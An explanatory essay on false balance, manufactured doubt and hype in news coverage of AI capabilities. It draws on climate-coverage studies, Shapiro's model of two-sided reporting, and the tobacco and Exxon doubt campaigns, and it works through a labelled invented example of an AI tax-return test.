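# False balance and manufactured doubt in public reporting on AI capabilities

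## What false balance and manufactured doubt mean

False balance occurs when a news story treats two opposed positions roughly equally although the evidence or expert opinion mostly supports one of them. Manufactured doubt is doubt that someone promotes about a finding to protect an interest, such as sales or freedom from regulation, rather than to improve understanding. The two often occur together because reporters who need a second side tend to use one that is readily available, such as one supplied by people promoting doubt. The best-known cases of both concern tobacco, vaccines and climate change. Artificial intelligence is a harder case because what AI systems can do changes within months, and AI companies can profit from exaggeration as well as from doubt.

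In an invented example, a newspaper reports that a new AI model correctly completed 83 of 100 tax returns in its developer's own test. The headline reads "AI passes tax exam, but experts are split". The founder of an accounting start-up calls the result the end of the routine tax practice. The story ends with a professor of accounting, who answers that the model does not understand tax and that nobody should use it for client work.

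A reader learns very little from the story about how good the model is at tax returns. The story gives no human score on the same 100 returns, so 83 could be excellent or alarming. It leaves out whether anyone outside the company marked the answers, and whether near-copies of the returns were in the model's training data. The reader also can't tell which of the two speakers most specialists would side with, or what either has to gain. Neither speaker disputes the 83. The founder is talking about the future of a trade, and the professor is talking about what "understand" means and what accountants should allow, but the headline makes their exchange look like a dispute over the test result.

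### Balance and false balance

The reporter followed the balance norm, the journalistic rule that a report on a dispute should give the main sides roughly equal attention. Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, quotes a 1989 formulation by the communication scholar Robert Entman that is narrower than usual newsroom practice. Entman asks for the views of "legitimate spokespersons" in a "significant dispute", so someone must first decide whether the dispute is significant and who can speak for each side. The BBC's guidelines, which Terzian also quotes, ask for "due weight", which need not be equal weight. A University of Melbourne essay, *‘Suicide for democracy.’ What is ‘bothsidesism’*, similarly argues that reporters owe each side equal consideration, but not necessarily equal space.

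Rietdijk and Archer describe several forms of false balance in *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping*. A reporter may set a qualified dissenter against a nearly unanimous field as if the field were evenly split. A reporter may also pair an expert with a non-expert. In 2020 the British tabloid *The Sun* billed a debate about lifting the coronavirus lockdown as one between "two experts", but one was a professor of international public health and the other was an associate editor of an internet magazine. A reporter may also counter a claim with an irrelevant fact. In 2014 a US television interviewer responded to a government report on climate change by bringing up a very cold winter in the Northeast, which could be read as a challenge to the report. Rietdijk and Archer add in a footnote that reducing six or seven well-supported positions to a two-sided debate may also mislead.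 This matters for AI because the press often sorts people into skeptics, who doubt large claims about the technology, and boosters, who promote them.

None of this may be visible in the story itself. Terzian imagines someone who finds an unsigned painting and takes it to the only two painting experts in a university department. One says it is by a famous artist and the other says it is not. The owner has no reason to trust one over the other, and so reasonably suspends judgment. A newspaper then runs a similar story about another painting, but omits that one of its two experts relied on a method that the vast majority of art historians reject. The reader can't tell this case from the first, and so wrongly suspends judgment too.

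Whether a story has false balance depends on evidence outside the story, so nobody can identify it without knowing how strongly that evidence supports each position. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) write in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* that balancing reduces bias only if the evidence for the two positions is equal. They discuss an alternative called weight-of-evidence reporting, which includes dissent and also tells the audience where most evidence and expert opinion lie. Reporters can do this without settling what is true. In the tax story, a sentence on how outside testers had scored the model would have helped readers a lot.

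### Honest doubt and doubt with a purpose

*Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019) defines manufactured doubt as the efforts of organizations or individuals to hide the harmful effects of their products or actions "by manipulating science". Its five cases are tobacco, coal dust and black lung, the herbicide atrazine, sugar and heart disease, and climate change. The definition needs widening for AI, because the finding someone wants to obscure may be about a model's abilities rather than its harms. A company might want the public to doubt that its model can write dangerous code or that it fails at ordinary office work.

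Some skepticism aims at a better understanding of the question, and some has another aim, such as delaying a law, but both can use the same words. "That test does not measure real work" might come from a researcher who has found errors in the answer key, or from a lobbyist who has never looked at it. The speaker's motive doesn't affect whether the claim is true, and quite often it is. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarize a round of reviews by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, of the benchmarks (standard tests) that people use to compare models. The reviewers verified one benchmark, graded three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four more.

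Good doubt is difficult to tell from bad by motive, as Biddle and Leuschner (2015) show in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, even though they think climate science is full of harmful dissent. They consider an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, of $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted a report of the UN's climate panel. The offer rewarded only one kind of result, but scientists routinely set out to obtain a particular result, and science often benefits. The offer also had a political and economic agenda, but mixed motives can help science too, because the wish for credit or money spreads researchers over more lines of work than a pure love of truth would. Biddle and Leuschner find it plausible that dissent does harm when concern for truth plays no part in it, but they add that it is extremely difficult to show that a given scientist's dissent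 lacks any such concern.

de Melo-Martín (2023), in *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them*, reaches a similar verdict from the practical side. Anyone who wants to stop the deliberate production of ignorance needs a test that is reliable, so that it does not condemn useful research, and that works early, before the damage. Bad motives fail as such a test, because a person's motives are one thing and the quality of the research another. The sugar industry of the 1960s and 1970s paid for research on fat and heart disease that was arguably sound, and that research still drew attention away from sugar. Makers of opioid painkillers, for their part, helped to build a medical consensus that played down addiction. Interests can manufacture agreement too.

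Whether an objection is sound and whether someone manufactured it are separate questions. The first depends on evidence about the AI system, and the second depends on evidence about the objection's origin, such as who paid for it and what they knew in private. Someone can plant a sound objection or sincerely raise a wrong one. False balance doesn't require a bad motive, since a hurried reporter with two sincere sources can produce it.

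### Hype

Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, defines hype as inappropriate exaggeration of the positive aspects of science. Intemann points out that defining it as any claim for a technology that goes beyond the evidence would be too broad, because virtually every scientific generalization or prediction does that in some way. Intemann also argues that hype can occur without a false statement or an intention to deceive.

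One of Intemann's examples is a 2016 *Washington Post* story about stem cell therapy after strokes, whose headline described researchers as "stunned" by an experiment that helped a patient walk. The article noted that the trial had only eighteen patients and could test safety but not benefit. Readers could still easily conclude that the treatment worked. Calling this hype is partly a value judgment about what such reporting is for and how much enthusiasm is too much, so researchers cannot measure hype just by counting how often stories mention benefits and risks. A story that dwells on the benefits may be accurate if the risks are small.

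*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses the philosopher Placani's definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". A report can inflate capabilities with verbs such as "think" and "understand" even if it contains no false numbers. The professor in the tax story may have been objecting to this kind of inflation.

### Calibration, with numbers

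False balance and hype can both damage calibration, the match between how confident people are in claims and how often such claims prove true. In the standard example, which Yates (1982) describes in *External Correspondence*, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain, on 30% of the days given a 30% chance, and so on. Judging a person's calibration therefore requires a batch of claims.

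A common score for such judgments is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the probability the person gave and the outcome (1 if the claim proves true, 0 if it proves false). The average over many claims is the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong every time).

Suppose that claims of a certain kind are true 95% of the time. A reader who says "50%" to each of them is off by 0.5 whatever happens, so the expected squared error is 0.5², or 0.25. A reader who says "95%" is off by 0.05 on the true claims and by 0.95 on the false ones:

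0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

Yates gives a general formula for a person who assigns the same probability *c* to every claim in a batch of which a share *d* is true. The score is *d*(1 − *d*) + (*c* − *d*)². The first term reflects how mixed the batch is, and the person has no control over it. The second is the penalty for confidence that does not match the facts. For the reader who says "50%", the terms are 0.0475 and 0.2025, so about four fifths of the error comes from misplaced doubt. The same formula gives the other values here:

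| Share of claims that are true | Reader says 50% | Reader says 95% | Reader says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.4525 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.8575 | 0.95 |

The score in the "50%" column is the same in every row. When the evidence is divided, no other constant answer scores better, so balance is sometimes exactly right. On well-supported claims, answering 50% scores far worse than rounding 95% up to certainty. The bottom row shows the penalty for believing hype. The score is limited because it weights all claims equally, even though lives may depend on the one claim in twenty that is false.

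Two cautions from Yates apply to any survey of what people believe. First, participants in Yates's forecasting study tended to answer 50% when they felt they knew little about an event, yet how much they felt they knew had little to do with how well they forecast. Many "50%" answers about AI might therefore come from balanced news stories or from unfamiliarity. Second, scores for different sets of events can't be compared directly. Yates imagines two doctors who estimate the chance of a disease and score 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10% of the first doctor's patients had the disease, so answering "10%" every time would have scored 0.09. Among the second doctor's patients, 45% had it, so answering "45%" every time would have scored 0.2475. Only the second doctor showed some skill, by scoring better than the constant answer would have.

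### Capability claims, forecasts and value judgments

The speakers in the tax story talked past each other because they were making different kinds of statements, and the charge of false balance fits some kinds better than others.

A capability claim is a statement about what an existing AI system can do, such as "The model completed 83 of 100 returns," and people can test it now. The most certain example is a computer-checked proof, a mathematical proof in which a program such as Lean has verified every step. Once the program has accepted the proof, quoting a doubter adds nothing about whether it is valid. Most capability claims are less certain, and they go out of date quickly, especially for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the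 abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Willison (2026) dates the first of three jumps in AI coding ability to November 2025, when a model began to get most of Willison's everyday programming problems right. Yet Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, and Mantell and Stewart reported in October 2026 that the models could not yet automate the organization.

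The speed of AI progress matters for balance because a sincere, well-qualified doubter can be out of date if they are thinking of last year's model. Mantell and Stewart report that in only six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

Two experts who seem to contradict each other could also both be right, because they may be using different measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, stresses that this measure does not depend on the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Two models could therefore have the same loss but differ widely in how well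 they write code. A charge of false balance is strongest where several sound tests of the same ability agree. Where the tests are flawed or missing, quoting both sides may be the best a reporter can do.

A forecast is a claim about what AI will do or cause later, which nobody can test yet. The founder's "end of the routine tax practice" is a forecast, though it sounds like a report of the test. For forecasts, the weight of evidence consists of trends, past forecasting records and the spread of expert opinion. If experts disagree widely, presenting two opposed forecasts is not false balance, though two forecasts represent a wide range of views poorly. If nearly all experts agree, giving both sides equal space misrepresents what experts think, even though they may be wrong. Forecasts leave plenty of room for hype, which *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes as overpromising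 about the future. But reporters cannot leave forecasts out because, as Intemann observes, policymakers need predictions to know what rules a technology might require.

A value judgment concerns what people should do or what matters, like the professor's advice to keep the model away from clients. No test result alone can settle it, and a fair story may well give opposing values equal room. Rietdijk and Archer suggest that treating such questions as a matter for experts only may be a "false imbalance". But value judgments also depend partly on facts. The professor's advice is stronger if human preparers get 99 out of 100 returns right than if they get 70, and there is evidence to weigh on their accuracy.

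Everyday sentences about AI mix claims about capability, forecasts and value judgments. "AI can replace accountants" contains a claim that AI can prepare tax returns and a forecast about what firms and clients will do, usually with a hint of approval or alarm.

### From interests to law

False balance and manufactured doubt in news stories can affect what readers believe and what lawmakers do through a series of steps. Companies, researchers and campaigners have interests, and supply reporters with results and quotes. Reporters choose among these under deadlines and professional rules to produce stories. Scholars study the stories by content analysis, which means sorting a sample into defined categories and counting the stories in each. Readers use the stories to draw conclusions about what AI can do, and some of those conclusions reach lawmakers through votes, polls or letters. Any of these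 steps can fail or be bypassed. A lopsided story may not change its readers' beliefs, and a lobbyist can take doubt or hype directly to a legislator.

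## Why reporters give two sides equal space, and what this did to climate coverage

In the 1890s, a typical Republican newspaper in the United States called its own party's rallies "monster meetings" and often ignored the Democrats' rallies (Schudson, 2001, *The objectivity norm in American journalism*). American reporters came to treat objectivity as a moral duty only in the 1920s, and that duty included representing fairly each leading side in a political controversy.

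Historians often attribute the norm of balanced reporting to the telegraph, which made wordy opinion expensive to send, or to publishers who wanted to sell papers to both parties. Schudson doubts both explanations because newspapers were still blatantly partisan in 1900, long after they had come to rely on the telegraph, and because strident partisanship probably sold better than fairness. He gives more weight to needs within newsrooms. Editors wanted rules to control a growing staff, and reporters wanted to set themselves apart from press agents. By 1920 one critic counted nearly a thousand "bureaus of propaganda" in Washington. The norm was therefore partly a defense against public relations, although public relations campaigns later exploited it.

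### A substitute for checking

The sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued in 1972 that objectivity protects reporters from the risks of their trade, such as deadlines, libel suits and reprimands from superiors. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro 2014) retells one of Tuchman's examples. A Democratic senator says the United States is behind the Soviet Union in developing a certain missile. The reporter can't check this before the deadline, and perhaps can't check it at all, but can quote the Republican secretary of defense, who says the claim is false. The story then contains two accurate quotations, and neither party can easily accuse the reporter of favoring the other.

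Science reporters have the same problem. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, quote the communication researchers Dunwoody and Peters, who in 1992 called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". Few reporters know enough about a specialty to test a scientist's claims themselves, and deadlines would rarely let them try. Dunwoody and Peters thought this was true even of trained science writers. Dunwoody later defended the norm, up to a point, in Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*. Science writers may cover everything from nanotechnology to stem cells, and American readers tend to react badly when a reporter declares one position truer than another. The reporter prints several views to tell readers that the truth is among them.

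The method works better for political disputes about missiles than for science, because most readers know that the senator and the secretary belong to rival parties and can discount what each says, but few know how many climatologists agree with the one being quoted. The norm is also a poor guide to choosing the sides. According to the sociologist Herbert Gans, whom Boykoff and Boykoff also quote, journalists usually look for the dominant, most widespread or "most vocal" positions, so a small group can qualify by being loud. Shapiro notes that *The New York Times* kept routinely quoting the tobacco industry about smoking and cancer until 1979.

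### Counting balanced stories

Boykoff and Boykoff measured how the norm affected reporting on climate change in four leading US newspapers: *The Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. They searched for the phrase "global warming" in stories from 1988 to 2002, a period that began with the year the NASA scientist James Hansen warned Congress about it. Removing opinion pieces, letters and book reviews left 3,543 news articles, and they went through these in date order to draw a sample of 636. In a trial run, the two authors coded articles independently and agreed 93% of the time.

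Of the 636 articles, 340 dealt with whether humans contribute to warming. The authors sorted these by how each story treated the dispute:

| How the story treated human influence on warming | Share | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human influence and to purely natural causes | 52.65% | 179 |
| Gave both sides but stressed human influence | 35.29% | 120 |
| Gave both sides but stressed doubt about human influence | 6.18% | 21 |
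| Gave only the case for human influence | 5.88% | 20 |

Boykoff and Boykoff judged whether this balance was false by comparing the stories mainly with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel held that humans were contributing to warming, so the stories that gave both sides but stressed human influence came closest to the science. They then tested each year's share of balanced stories against the scientific consensus and found no significant departure in 1988 or 1989, but a significant one in every year from 1990 to 2002.

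The IPCC was a sensible standard because it had already done the checking that reporters couldn't do. But Boykoff and Boykoff write that the panel spoke "with increasing confidence" during the fifteen years they studied, and they cite its finding of a "discernible" human effect in a 1996 report. An evenly split story was therefore a smaller mistake in 1991 than in 2001, but the study coded both the same way.

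The change around 1990 suggests that the norm alone did not produce the balance, since the same papers had presumably followed it in 1988. Reporters then had more opponents to quote. Government officials overtook scientists as the most cited sources in 1989 and 1990, and industry groups helped to promote a small group of skeptical scientists who became regular voices in the news. A 1995 *Washington Post* article quoted Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist at a London forecasting company, who predicted that by 2000 people would probably regard the greenhouse theory as the century's biggest scientific gaffe.

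### Science and policy

Boykoff and Boykoff also coded 367 articles on what to do about warming. They found that 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to a range of options, from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. Another 11.17% favored caution or voluntary measures, and 10.63% favored immediate, mandatory action. They regarded the equal attention as biased too, because they believed scientists had reached a consensus for immediate and mandatory action.

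The journalist John Fleck objected to this in 2005 on the blog Inkstain. Fleck argued that the IPCC describes what is happening and what would follow from various levels of emissions, and leaves it to politics to weigh the costs and benefits of acting. A story that quotes people for and against mandatory cuts covers a real political debate. Boykoff and Boykoff had some evidence for their view, including a 1990 declaration by a conference of more than 700 scientists that urged countries to act immediately. But deciding what to do is a value judgment even when scientists agree on it, and their expertise covers only part of it.

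Fleck was right about this, and Maxwell Boykoff later moved toward the same position. In 2008 Boykoff criticized a debate moderator who had asked US presidential candidates whether climate change was "a serious threat and caused by human activity". He said there was clear consensus on the cause, but that the seriousness was a judgment call that deserved debate. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) welcomed the change and accepted that the original study had found significant problems in how journalists described the science. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the 52.65% figure, but it does make the 78.20% figure poor evidence of false balance.

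### Whether the public was misled

Fleck also doubted that the coverage had done much harm, because polls showed that most Americans accepted warming anyway. The argument came from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who wrote, in a passage that appears on the blog RealClimate (2005), that efforts to convince the public were "pretty much wasted on the convinced". Later polls supported Pielke. *New public opinion poll on global warming* (Gavin, 2006) discusses a Zogby poll in which about 70% of Americans thought that warming was happening. *The Battle for U.S. Public Opinion on Climate Change is Over* (Pielke, 2007) cites a New York Times/CBS News poll in which 84% said that human activity was at least contributing.

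"At least contributing" is a low bar, and other wordings gave lower numbers. A reader who replied to Fleck cited a Fox News poll in which 35% blamed human behavior and 24% blamed a mixture of human and natural causes, for a total of 59%. That is still a majority, so Pielke and Fleck were right that most of the public had not rejected the science.

But balanced stories mainly misrepresent how far scientists agree, and much of the public was wrong about this. In a 2004 poll that Shapiro cites, 52% of those with an opinion said that scientists were divided about the existence and impact of global warming, while 45% said that the great majority agreed it existed and could do significant damage. In 2010, only 52% of Americans said that most scientists believed warming was occurring. A review of twenty years of polls, summarized on Big Think, found that a strong majority accepted warming but the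 public was unsure whether most scientists did.

Shapiro found signs that newspapers did little to clear up this confusion, though they may not have caused it. Daily newspaper readers were 18 percentage points more likely than others to know which party controlled the House of Representatives, and 15 points more likely to know the name of the British prime minister. They were only slightly more likely to say there was solid evidence of warming, and the difference was not statistically significant. This held among Republicans, Democrats and independents.

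According to Shapiro, public acceptance of warming grew in the 1990s, when balanced stories were the norm, and largely stopped moving toward expert opinion in the 2000s, when such stories were becoming rarer. This timing makes it hard to blame balance for what people believed about warming itself. Other influences, such as party politics, must have mattered a great deal, so isolating the effect of a balanced story takes experiments on readers.

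Poll answers also have no consequences for the people who give them, so Shapiro looked at a case in which people acted on their beliefs. Between 1998 and 2006, nearly a third of articles in leading British newspapers about a supposed link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine presented arguments for and against the link. Reviews of the medical evidence found no support for it, yet 53% of British adults said the evidence was equal on both sides. Uptake fell for that vaccine but not for other childhood vaccines. Parents may have been reacting to the original scare and to campaigners as well as to the balanced stories.

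### Coverage after 2005

Researchers kept citing *Balance as bias* as evidence about current journalism long after its data ended in 2002. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) updated it with a random sample of 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two people coded each article independently. Of the 2,662 articles that gave a view on the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90%) portrayed humans as a significant cause, two named humans as the only cause, 150 (about 6%) gave human and natural causes equal weight, and 113 (about 4%) played down or denied the human role.

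The drop in the share of balanced stories from 53% to 6% exaggerates the change, because the two studies measured different things. The newer one included letters and editorials, unlike the older one, and dropped the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The studies also categorized stories differently, with Boykoff and Boykoff sorting them by how they handled the two sides and McAllister and colleagues by the cause they portrayed. One of their examples of an accurate article is a report on a senator's plan for a bill to cut emissions, which took the human cause for granted. Still, only 6.9% of the relevant articles in *The New York Times* and 3.9% of those in *The Washington Post* were balanced, and differences in coding are unlikely to explain all of such a large drop.

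Accuracy varied over time and between papers. The worst year was 2010, at 82%, just after someone had hacked and published climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia. The best was 2015, the year of the Paris climate agreement, at 96%. Three conservative papers did markedly worse than the rest:

| Newspaper | Human role significant | Balanced | Human role played down or denied |
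|---|---|---|---|
| *National Post* (Canada) | 70.8% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| *Daily Telegraph* and *Sunday Telegraph* (Australia) | 71.2% | 15.4% | 13.5% |
| *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday* (Britain) | 72.5% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| *Guardian* and *Observer* (Britain) | 95.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% |

The samples for the Australian and British conservative papers were small (52 and 80 articles), and all three results passed only a lenient statistical test. The *National Post* and the *Daily Mail* ran about twice as many articles that dismissed the human role in climate change as articles that gave both sides equal space. If the pattern is real, a rule against false balance would have missed most of the problem at these two papers.

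McAllister and colleagues did not investigate why coverage improved. They summarize an earlier study by Maxwell Boykoff, which dates the change in US papers to 2005 and 2006 and found no significant departure from the consensus in British papers even in 2003 and 2004. The scientific evidence had become stronger, which gave reporters less to balance. Professional habits also changed. The University of Florida's *Science, Environmental Journalists Warming To New Notions Of "Objectivity"* (2014) describes interviews by Hiles and Hinnant, which suggest that some environmental reporters had stopped trying to give both sides and were reporting what the weight of evidence supported. Shapiro notes that the BBC clarified its guidelines on minority views in 2010, partly because of criticism of its coverage of climate change and other science.

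Shapiro reports that 34% of climate articles in *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal* still included a skeptical voice in 2009 and 2010. This is compatible with a 90% accuracy rate if reporters quote skeptics and then explain why most scientists disagree. Brüggemann and Engesser found a shift toward this kind of reporting in a 2017 study cited by McAllister and colleagues.

McAllister believes that false balance has moved from coverage of the science to coverage of what to do about climate change. McAllister told Donald in *The Media's Role in the Crisis* that articles on climate action give skeptics and advocates of delay more space than relevant experts or policymakers. Boykoff similarly described a shift from denial toward undermining particular policies, in CIRES's *Majority of climate change news coverage now accurate* (2021). McAllister and Boykoff's own study can't confirm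 this, because it coded only coverage of the causes of climate change. The best evidence they cite is a 2020 study by Wetts, who found that three US papers gave press releases against climate action about twice as much coverage as releases in favor of it.

Fleck's old objection applies here as well. An opponent of a carbon tax may simply value present income more highly than its supporters do.

An accuracy rate also leaves out stories that nobody writes. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports that media coverage of climate change fell by 14% in 2025. One possible reason it gives is that journalists hesitate to connect events such as wildfires to climate change because the science has become so politicized.

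### Shapiro's model

Shapiro built a mathematical model to work out when two-sided reporting informs the public. It contains four kinds of players:

- A voter chooses a policy between 0 and 1. The right policy is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the voter doesn't know which. The voter's loss is the squared distance from the right policy, so a voter who stays at 0.5 always loses 0.25.
- Experts are either unanimous and correct, or evenly split. A randomly chosen expert is right with probability γ (gamma), and the chance that the experts are unanimous is 2γ − 1. If γ is 0.9, they are unanimous 80% of the time.
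- Two special interests want opposite policies, one as close to 0 as possible and the other as close to 1. They know what the experts think. Each can pay to have a spokesperson with credentials on call. This is cheap when experts are split. It costs more when all of them disagree with the interest, which must then make a non-expert look like an expert.
- A journalist calls one expert at random and then asks the opposing interest for a reply. If the interest has a spokesperson, the story gives both sides. Otherwise it gives only the expert's view.

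The voter understands all of this, and so what a two-sided story reveals depends on when the interests hire:

| When the interests hire | What a two-sided story reveals | Voter's expected loss | Loss if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when experts are split | That experts are split | (1 − γ)/2 | 0.05 |
| Never | No such stories appear | γ(1 − γ) | 0.09 |
| Always | Nothing | 1/4 | 0.25 |

Balanced reporting works well in the top row. The journalist calls two experts and learns whether they agree, and the voter ends up better informed than if the journalist had printed only the first expert's view. Shapiro thinks this is the typical case, because on most subjects the stakes are modest and a fake expert is hard to pass off.

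A numerical example shows how the players can end up in the bottom row, which is the dangerous one. Suppose that moving the policy from 0 to 1 is worth 1 to an interest, a spokesperson costs 0.15 when experts are split, and a fake expert costs 0.45. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that at first nobody hires. A one-sided story then moves the voter to 0.9 or 0.1. By adding a second side, the interest that the story hurts would bring the voter back to 0.5 and gain 0.4. When experts are split, the journalist's first call reaches an opponent half the time, so a spokesperson is worth 0.2 on average. This is more than the 0.15 a spokesperson costs, so both interests hire one.

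One-sided stories now appear only when experts are unanimous, so the voter trusts them completely and moves their belief to 0 or 1. This raises the value of blocking such a story from 0.4 to 0.5. Because a fake expert costs 0.45, an interest that faces a consensus now buys one. Every story then has two sides, so the voter learns nothing from the coverage.

If γ is only 0.7, a one-sided story moves the voter less. A spokesperson is then worth 0.1 and a fake expert 0.2, so it is possible that the interests hire neither, and the voter's expected loss is then 0.21. (It is also possible that both interests always hire.) When γ is 0.9, the loss is 0.25, so the voter is worse off even though the experts know more. Shapiro uses this result to explain why ignorance about climate change lasted so long. The likelier a consensus is, the more an unopposed expert can damage an interest, and the more the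 interest will pay someone to oppose that expert.

The journalist in Shapiro's model takes no money from either interest and need not favor either policy. Shapiro assumes that a few journalists are secretly partisan and that the rest want the public to see that they are neutral. A partisan journalist asks for a reply only when the first expert says something unwelcome. A two-sided story therefore suggests that its author is neutral, so neutral journalists ask for a reply every time, even when this leaves the public with almost no information.

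Another outcome is equally stable. If journalists never ask for replies, the interests have no reason to hire anyone, and journalists then have no reason to ask. Shapiro suggests this may help explain differences between countries. American journalists were nearly twice as likely as German ones to say that objectivity means expressing each side's position fairly, while German journalists most often said it means going beyond the two sides' statements to the hard facts. The German press gave climate skeptics far less attention, and the German public accepted human-caused warming more readily. A comparison of eleven countries found a similar pattern, but those countries also differ in their politics and industries.

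Unlike the journalist in Shapiro's model, real journalists can call ten experts, read an IPCC report, and write that one of the two people in a story speaks for nearly everyone in the field. When they do, a fake expert is much less useful to a special interest. Reporting on the causes of climate change improved after 2005 even though the economic stakes remained enormous, which suggests that newspapers can keep quoting dissenters without leaving readers as uninformed as the voter in Shapiro's model.

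## How tobacco and oil companies manufactured doubt

In Shapiro's model, an interest group that faces a scientific consensus hires someone with credentials to dispute it. American cigarette makers began doing this on a large scale in the winter of 1953–54. Two surgeons had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a landmark medical article confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. By late 1953, the popular press was telling smokers about the link.

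### Tobacco from 1953 to 1972

On December 14, 1953, the heads of almost all the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. *Conspiring to Fight Science* describes how they agreed to fight the evidence together through public relations, which had worked for them before. They hired John Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Hill advised them to fund scientific research rather than shun it, and to publicize the views of scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease.

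Three weeks later, the companies bought space in more than 400 newspapers for "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They told smokers that authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and that there was no proof cigarettes were one of the causes. They also promised to fund research into smoking and health. The claim about disagreement was partly true in 1954, when some respected scientists still had doubts. It was much less true after the US Surgeon General reported on the hazards of smoking in 1964, but the companies kept making it.

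The research money went through the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the companies and Hill set up in 1954. It gave grants to scientists. Its scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a well-known geneticist, and it hired Robert Hockett as his deputy. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that Hockett had been the first scientific director of a foundation that the sugar industry formed in 1943 to fund research supporting its position.

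Little's committee sent a booklet on the "cigarette controversy" to 176,800 American doctors and another 15,000 copies to editors, reporters, columnists and members of Congress. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes these figures from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. A poll two years later found no noticeable alarm in the press or the public about the latest attacks on smoking. The booklet may not fully explain this, since people who enjoy smoking have their own reasons not to worry.

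The tobacco industry's most famous sentence, "Doubt is our product," comes from a 1969 proposal at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to add defensive text about health to its advertisements. The author considered doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the minds of the general public. The proposal is good evidence of a plan to create a controversy, but evidence that the company's leaders knew the facts did not favor cigarettes has to come from other documents. People often read the sentence as a confession of lying, but the author may have believed that the facts did favor cigarettes, since the same passage, which SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces, adds that a controversy would give the company a chance to present "the real facts about smoking and health".

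The companies had a separate body for lobbying and publicity, the Tobacco Institute, which they funded in proportion to their shares of the US market, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*. In a 1972 memo to the institute's president, Fred Panzer, who handled its public relations, described the industry's approach as a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to a later legal complaint quoted by SourceWatch. The strategy also included encouraging scientific research as the only way to settle the question. A call for more research is hard to object to, because every field has open questions, but it implies that the existing evidence isn't enough.

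Panzer cared about the public partly because it included judges, juries and elected officials. In a passage in *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*, Panzer warned that they formed their beliefs on the "public opinion front". Decades later, the industry's lawyers needed a new defense. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor describes the one they used as the claim that everyone had always known smoking was harmful, although no one had proof, and that smokers with cancer therefore had only themselves to blame.

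### Exxon and Mobil

Oil companies started from a different position, because Exxon's own scientists did some of the early research on global warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared what company staff wrote for one another and for scientists with what the public read in "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of editorials that ran on the opinion page of *The New York Times*.

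One of the two authors coded each of the 187 documents by its position on whether warming was real and human-caused. Both independently coded a random sample of 36 and agreed on the overall position 89% of the time. Up to 1990 they treated doubt that the world was warming as reasonable, and up to 1995 they did the same for doubt that humans were responsible, because the IPCC reached those conclusions in those years.

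| Type of document | Documents | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. In 1997, before the Kyoto climate negotiations, Mobil told readers that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" that could throw economies into turmoil.

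The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, 11 of 18 documents both accepted and doubted human-caused warming, three only accepted it, and four only doubted it. Exxon's staff thought that carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet but also stressed how much they didn't know, while the advertorials mostly gave the public just the uncertainty.

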